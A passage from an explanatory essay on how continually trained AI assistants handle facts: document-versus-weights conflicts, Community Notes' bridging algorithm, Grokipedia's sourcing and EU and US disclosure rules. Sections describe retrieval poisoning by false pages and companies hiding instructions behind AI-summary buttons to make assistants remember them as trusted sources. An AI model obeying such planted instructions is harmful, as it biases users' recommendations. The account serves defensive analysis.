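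In other cases, an answer conflicted with its own source. Several weeks after Pope Francis died, Copilot named him as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. Gemini described Donald Trump's second term as a future possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. Both errors are consistent with an old fact in the weights overriding the document, but tests from outside the model cannot confirm this.

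No fixed rule resolves conflicts between a document and the model's weights. An assistant that always follows the document can change its answer about the capital of France because of a single false page, while one that always follows its weights will keep naming the previous pope after a new one is elected. A developer could let a recent, authoritative document decide questions about office-holders, and require a second source before accepting that a long-settled fact has changed. Anand's experiment with edited models gives reason for caution, because repeated changes to the weights altered how strongly a model favoured its own answer over a document.

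These figures describe products from mid-2025, and the reviewers worked for the broadcasters whose material the assistants were using. The BBC's own results suggest improvement: the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, though the two rounds used slightly different methods. The 2026 audits described earlier measured repeated falsehoods rather than citation quality, so they don't show whether citations have improved since.

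A citation also helps only readers who check it. Google users are roughly half as likely to click on news links when an AI summary appears, according to *Revealed*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR.

### False documents and altered memories

Someone can mislead an assistant that uses retrieval without influencing its training. A false page is enough if the search finds little else on the subject, and the Pravda network seems to reach chatbots this way. Two assistants in the EBU study cited a site that Czech military intelligence had designated as a source of Russian disinformation.

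Assistants could refuse to answer when the only source is weak, but they now refuse less often than they used to. They refused 17 of the 3,113 questions that the EBU's broadcasters asked. The EBU's report also cites NewsGuard's finding that the share of questions chatbots didn't answer fell from 31% to 0% between August 2024 and August 2025, as they began to search the web. Requiring two independent sources would block many planted stories, but it would also block a true notice that only the ferry company has published.

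An editor can see a false page in a store and delete it from the index without retraining the model. But a store doesn't prevent errors. Somebody must first notice them, and deleting a page achieves little if 100 other sites carry the same text.

Personal memory is vulnerable in a similar way. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes companies that hid instructions behind website buttons offering an AI summary. The companies wanted the visitor's assistant to remember them as trusted sources, which could bias its later recommendations. In 60 days of email traffic, the researchers found 50 such attempts from 31 real companies. They did not measure how often the attempts changed an answer. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

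Such a note affects one user, who can usually find it in the settings and delete it. But if the developer trains on that user's chats, the recommendation could end up in the weights. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) recommends that an assistant save a note only when the user intended it, record where it came from, and check it again for age and tampering before using it. It also advises developers to enforce access limits in ordinary software, because instructions to the model are unreliable. Microsoft gives no figures on how many attacks these design principles stop.

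### What still belongs in the weights

An external store can hold a ferry timetable but not the skill of planning a weekend around it. An experienced travel agent notices when a connection is too tight or when a family with small children needs a different route, but may never have written down how. Users' reactions to an assistant's plans contain some of this tacit knowledge, which is the strongest reason to train on them. This fits the public evidence, since Cursor's measured gains are in how well Composer edits code, not in which facts it knows.

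Using a store well is such a skill. The assistant has to choose search terms, notice that an article is old, judge whether a passage supports a claim, and say when the sources are inadequate. Many of the failures in the EBU study were of this kind, and a better store would not have fixed them. A user who complains that a link doesn't support the answer is giving feedback that could help.

A training example meant to teach a model the skill of planning a trip may also teach it the timetable in the example. Counting only the assistant's words in the loss does not fully prevent this. Slocum and colleagues found that it weakened the learning of false claims but did not stop it. A developer could replace the real places and times with invented ones that vary between examples, so that memorising one timetable would not help with the others. Nobody has yet tested, at the scale of a deployed assistant,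 whether a model trained this way learns the skill without the facts.

The following division puts information where people can correct it most easily, and reserves the weights for what the model needs in almost every answer or cannot get from a document.

| Information | Where to keep it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language, coding, planning, judging sources | Weights | No document can supply these skills, and user feedback can improve them |
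| Stable, well-documented facts, such as capitals | Weights, with sources in the shared store | Many answers depend on them, and later training text tends to repeat them |
| Office-holders, timetables, prices, recent news | Shared store | They change, and an editor can correct a dated entry within minutes |
| Disputed claims | Shared store, with the label "disputed" and each side's sources | A probability in the weights cannot show who disagrees or why |
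| Superseded facts | Shared store, with start and end dates | People still ask about the past |
| A user's preferences and plans | Personal memory | They concern one person, who can inspect and delete them |
| One user's unconfirmed report of a shared fact | Nowhere until an editor confirms it, then the shared store | It may be wrong, and others would take it as established |
| Passwords, or private details about other people | Nowhere | A leak could do serious harm, and no other user needs them |

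## Who decides which sources count, and what the law requires

An editor who confirms a report before adding it to a store has to decide which sources are good enough. Provenance records can show whether a claim about the Sunday ferry came from the company's notice, from one passenger, or from 300 people who read the same post, but not which of these to believe. Wikipedia's editors and the users who write Community Notes on X have made these decisions in public for years, while the encyclopedia Grokipedia leaves them to a language model.

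### Wikipedia's rules for sources

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check a statement against a reliable published source, and a companion rule excludes editors' own research. A passenger who found the harbour empty can't cite that experience, however sure she is, but she can cite the ferry company's notice, because editors accept an organisation's own word on plain facts about itself. Editors also may not cite Wikipedia or pages that copied from it, which helps prevent a mistake in Wikipedia from coming back as apparent confirmation of itself.

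English Wikipedia has a public list of sources that editors have argued about repeatedly. Its ratings include "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated", and each entry links to the discussions behind its rating. The ratings can change. A newspaper can be reliable on politics but not on medicine. A developer could use the list to rank stored documents, but would be adopting one community's judgement.

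Every article has a revision history that shows who changed what and when, and any editor can restore an earlier version. When editors disagree, they argue on the article's discussion page and can then ask outsiders to comment. Whoever closes such a discussion is supposed to judge the arguments by the site's policies, not count votes. An elected Arbitration Committee handles the worst disputes, but it rules only on editors' conduct, not on the content of articles.

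Carlini and colleagues estimate that Wikipedia editors undo most vandalism within a day. Plausible falsehoods on pages that get little attention can survive much longer. In 2005, an anonymous editor wrote that the American journalist John Seigenthaler had been a suspect in the Kennedy assassinations, and the claim stayed up for more than four months. On Chinese Wikipedia, one editor spent about a decade inventing episodes of medieval Russian history, often citing sources that few readers could check, before a novelist exposed the hoax in 2022.

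For roughly a decade, a small group of administrators dominated Croatian Wikipedia, slanted its articles on the country's fascist past and blocked editors who objected. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts all the Wikipedia editions, published an assessment in 2021. The Croatian edition's rules on sources were much the same as those elsewhere, but its community was small enough for a few people to control how editors applied them.

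### Agreement across viewpoints on Community Notes

Community Notes lets users of X attach a note to a post they consider misleading, and other users rate the note. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) dates its public launch to 2021 and describes it as the largest deployment of crowdsourced fact-checking to date. Under a method called bridging, X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, whereas a simple vote would let the larger political camp decide.

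The software first learns to predict the ratings. *Helpful* counts as 1, *somewhat helpful* as 0.5 and *not helpful* as 0, as *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the prediction for rater u and note n as

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is the overall level of the ratings, and iᵤ is the rater's general tendency to approve. The factors fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. The note's intercept, iₙ, is the approval that the other terms don't account for. X shows the note if iₙ is at least 0.40.

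The software fits all these numbers to the ratings together, with a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times as heavy for intercepts as for viewpoint factors, so the fit tends to attribute approval to a shared viewpoint where possible. Nobody labels users as liberal or conservative. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that the algorithm itself finds the viewpoints, as the characteristics that best explain differences in how people vote.

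Suppose 100 people rate two notes about the ferry. Eighty have a viewpoint factor of +1 and twenty have −1. Note A links to the company's announcement, and note B blames the government for the cancellation. To simplify the arithmetic, let μ be 0.3 and every iᵤ be zero, and ignore the penalties.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among the 80 raters at +1 | 80% | 95% |
| Approval among the 20 raters at −1 | 80% | 20% |
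| Approval among all 100 | 80% | 80% |
| Viewpoint factor fₙ | 0 | 0.375 |
| Intercept iₙ | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| Shown to everyone | Yes | No |

For note B, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.275 + 0.375 = 0.95 for the larger camp and 0.3 + 0.275 − 0.375 = 0.20 for the smaller one, as in the table. Both notes have the same overall approval, but only note A passes.

The notes that pass appear to be accurate, at least on some subjects. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Allen, Desai and colleagues checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. Vaccines have a large scientific literature that note writers can cite, so the figure may not hold for breaking news.

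The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, examined more than 1.7 million notes written up to March 2025 and found that over 90% had never been made public. Some of the hidden notes were surely bad or redundant, so this share does not measure how many good corrections were lost. For notes that did become public, the average wait fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to about two weeks in 2025. In two weeks, a developer on Cursor's five-hour cycle would release 67 checkpoints.

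Rating also takes people a lot of time. *Birdwatch* (2022), which uses the system's original name, reports that in the first data set, 3,261 people gave 124,241 ratings to 7,088 notes, or about 18 per note. At that rate, a million claims from users' chats would need about 18 million ratings.

Bridging measures agreement, which is only indirect evidence of truth. A note that makes a true claim stays hidden if one camp rejects it, and a false note can pass if both camps share a mistake. The scale also has only one dimension. According to *Two Fault Lines*, X uses one to avoid overfitting and expects to add more as the data grow. If the scale separates left from right but the dispute about the ferry is between islanders and mainlanders, the software will treat the islanders' objections as noise, and the mainland majority will win as in an ordinary vote.

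Coordinated accounts could exploit the rule too. Half of them could vote with the left for some months and half with the right, and then all approve the same false note, which would look like agreement between opponents. X has a deterrent. *Auditing the Auditors* explains that a note with a low enough intercept can count against its author and everyone who rated it helpful. This penalty may also discourage honest raters from supporting an unpopular correction.

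### Rewarding agreement in training

A developer could apply this rule to feedback on an assistant's replies. Preference training normally rewards average approval, so a reply with the content of note A and one with the content of note B would both earn 0.80. If the reward were the intercept instead, A would earn 0.50 and B would earn 0.275, and training would favour A, which both camps accept. This might slow the political drift that Törnberg and colleagues simulated. The developer would still need enough users from the other side to estimate the scale.

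The method fits private chats less well than public posts. Many people rate the same note, but usually only one person sees a given reply, so the developer would have to group replies that make the same claim. Training might also teach the assistant to please both camps by avoiding the question, for example by telling the passenger to check with the ferry company. Törnberg and colleagues' pooling experiments used ordinary preferences, so they don't show whether a bridging reward would work better.

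### Grokipedia

Elon Musk launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as an AI-powered alternative to Wikipedia. xAI's model Grok chooses Grokipedia's sources, whereas volunteers argue about sources on Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared all 885,279 entries on the site at launch with English Wikipedia. Many entries were adapted from Wikipedia, and those with an open Creative Commons licence were on average 90% similar to the corresponding Wikipedia article.

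Grokipedia's articles cited twice as many sources as Wikipedia's, but a smaller share of these sources were reliable and a larger share unreliable. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while English Wikipedia cited neither. These citations are a trivial part of the total, but they show that nothing reliably kept such sites out. The study's reliability measures come partly from Wikipedia's editors, so the comparison partly reflects Wikipedia's own standards.

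A second study, *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), compared 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-revised articles with Grokipedia's versions and later added 200 articles on core topics, collected in September 2026. In both sets, academic and news sources made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's academic share was lower in 69% of the most-revised pairs and 88% of the core-topic pairs.

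That conflicts with *What did Elon change?*, which found that Grokipedia relied more heavily on academic sources than Wikipedia did. Both may be right, since one covers the whole site at launch and the other covers important or heavily edited subjects. *Epistemic Substitution* counted fewer citations per 1,000 words on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, which is compatible with Grokipedia having twice as many per article if its articles are more than twice as long.

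These comparisons classify the websites that articles cite, but they do not test whether the cited pages support the articles' claims. In the European Broadcasting Union's study, assistants often cited sources that did not support what they said. Another risk for continual training is that developers add Grokipedia to their training data. Other models would then learn from one model's selection of sources in what looks like an independent reference work.

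### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act relies largely on disclosure to regulate general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It does not require developers to keep a general assistant's answers true. It has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI used in hiring, education and border control.

Since August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary must disclose whether the model trained on data from users' interactions with the company's products, including chats with its AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for not complying.

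The summary covers all stages of training, including preference training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) doesn't require companies to report material that a model only retrieves while answering, unless the model actively learns from it. For example, a developer can fetch a ferry notice without reporting it, but if the developer also trains on the chats about the ferry, the summary has to mention user data.

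The summary would not have to mention the ferry, however. The template asks for the types of user data and the products they came from, not individual items. For scraped web pages, larger companies list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, which could easily leave out an island's local news site. They update the summary every six months, or sooner if new training data change it in a materially significant way. A model updated every five hours would go through about 876 updates in that time, and one line about user chats could cover all of them.

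The summary lacks detail because of its purpose, which *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes as helping people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. Someone tracing a false claim about Harbour Bridge would learn from the summary only that the developer trains on chats.

Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The European Commission's *Article 15* also lists measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. These duties would cover a tool that ranks job applicants and learns from recruiters' choices, but would not normally cover an assistant that answers questions about ferries.

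High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, and a new one after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, the European Commission's *Article 43* does not count a change as a substantial modification if the developer specified it in advance and documented it for the first assessment, so a system that learns daily does not need a new assessment for each planned update. Changes outside that plan can trigger a new assessment. The test in the European Commission's *Recital 128* is whether a change may affect compliance with the Act.

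The developer carries out this assessment without an outside body for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists. The Act also leaves open how specific a plan must be. A developer could hardly list next year's office-holders in advance, but could describe which sources are allowed to change an answer and which tests the new checkpoint must pass.

In 2026, the European Union postponed the main high-risk duties through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

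| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary of training content | New general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Public summary of training content | Models already on the market by then | 2 August 2027 |
| Article 15 on feedback loops and poisoning | High-risk uses such as hiring (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15 on feedback loops and poisoning | AI in regulated products such as lifts (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

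The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 43 is in Section 5, so it still applies from the general start date of 2 August 2026, but there is little to assess under it until the requirements in Section 2 apply. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, and the Commission warns that its online text does not yet include the changes.

A system already on the market before the new dates has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but one that public authorities are to use must comply by August 2030. It is debatable whether a long series of weight updates changes a system's design, since a developer could claim that the design is the same even if the system's answers have changed.

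### California's disclosure law and FDA change plans

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to describe their training data on their websites. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the aim as helping consumers compare systems and judge how far to trust them. Developers' descriptions must include when they collected the data and whether they are still collecting it, which is useful to know about a model that learns from chats.

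California's timing is stricter than the EU's six months. Developers must post the description before release and again before each substantial modification, according to Alston & Bird's *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency Bill*. The law's definition of substantial modification, as reproduced in ETO's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, includes retraining that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, but sets no numerical threshold. A developer that releases several checkpoints a day could argue that no single one is a material change, even if a month of them together is. Comparing each checkpoint with the last version the developer described would close this gap.

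The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for approving changes in advance. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a medical device. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without submitting a new application.

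Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures on X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set. If the company wants the software to detect tumours as well, it has to apply again.

A similar plan for an assistant could specify which user data may enter an update, how far the log-likelihood difference on stable facts may fall, and when the developer must roll back. It would be harder to write than a plan for X-ray software because an assistant answers questions about almost everything, while X-ray software does one job and developers can compare its answers with later diagnoses.

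### Change logs, fact panels and outside audit

Users of an assistant could benefit from something like Wikipedia's revision history. Developers could publish changes in the assistant's answers to a fixed list of questions, with dates and reasons, since a list of changes to billions of weights would be unreadable. After the false report about Harbour Bridge, the entry might read: "We withdrew checkpoints 212 to 226 because they were trained on a false report that the bridge had closed. We used the road authority's notice to correct the answer." Someone who had relied on the earlier answer could then find out what had happened.

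Such a log should not identify who sent the false report. It could help attackers by showing them which of their claims had been accepted, so a developer might delay publishing some entries. The Merkle roots described earlier would let outsiders detect later changes to the log, but not entries that the developer never recorded.

The developer could also let an independent panel choose the test questions, perhaps one made up of librarians, statisticians, journalists and people with opposing political views. The panel would record a source and a date for each answer and revise the answer when the fact changes. It could publish some questions so that people can judge whether they are fair, and keep others secret so that developers can't train on them. If several companies took the same test after every update, the results would show when their models began to disagree, which no company can see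 from its own tests.

Outside auditors would check whether the developer follows its own rules. They could compare the provenance records with the training data and see whether anyone released a checkpoint that had failed a test. They can't repeat every evaluation at Cursor's pace, but they can take samples. If a company releases 144 checkpoints in a month and five break the rules, an auditor who examines 20 at random has a 53% chance of picking at least one of the five. Examining 60 would raise this to about 94%.

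Community Notes is unusually easy to audit because X publishes the code and the ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* both recomputed notes' scores from the published code, without needing X's permission. A developer can't publish its users' private chats, so an audit of an assistant would depend on a few people with confidential access. If the developer selects and pays those people, they have a reason to be lenient. A regulator could assign them instead, but that would give the regulator more power over the process.

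### The fear of an official truth

Any body that influences which facts an assistant gives has some power over all of the assistant's users at once. A government, an owner or a determined faction might take control of that body, as a group of administrators did with Croatian Wikipedia. The result could be harder to notice in a model than in an encyclopedia, because a change in the weights doesn't leave a page that readers can compare with an earlier version.

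Honest experts can also treat a question as settled too soon. In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, when the virus's origin was again under serious discussion. An equally confident panel could have made assistants reject the claim during those months, and training models on their answers might have prolonged the rejection.

Defenders of such bodies can reply that developers already decide which sources count when they filter messages, pick test questions and rank search results, usually without publishing their reasons. This is a good argument for openness but a weaker one for a single panel, because developers with different policies make different mistakes, while an error by a panel they all follow would reach everyone.

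Several panels with different funders and members would reduce that danger. They would not need the power to block an update, since each could publish its results and the developer could explain why it disagreed. Their agreement would mean little if they all relied on the same news agency, just as models with shared training data are poor checks on one another.

When panels disagree, the assistant can report the dispute with each side's sources. This protects minority views that may turn out to be right, but it also rewards people who manufacture doubt, such as a well-funded group that could object to every inconvenient statistic. A workable rule would be to label a claim "disputed" only when an objector provides evidence that others can check.

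People also need a way to appeal. Seigenthaler could have corrected the article about himself if he had known about it, but members of the public can't edit a model's weights. A developer could accept complaints about specific factual answers, have someone who did not make the original decision review them, and publish the outcomes. A small ferry company should be able to win an appeal with a copy of its timetable, without hiring a lawyer. Coordinated groups would also file complaints, so reviewers should give more weight to the evidence than to the number of complaints.

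The most useful limit is to keep such bodies to claims that people can check against public evidence. A fact panel can use police records to confirm that officers in New South Wales charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires, but it should not decide whether arson or climate change deserves more attention in a discussion of the bushfires. A panel can still be unfair even if every answer on its list is correct, for example by testing facts that embarrass one party and leaving out those that embarrass the other. Drawing the questions at random from a large public collection would make this harder.
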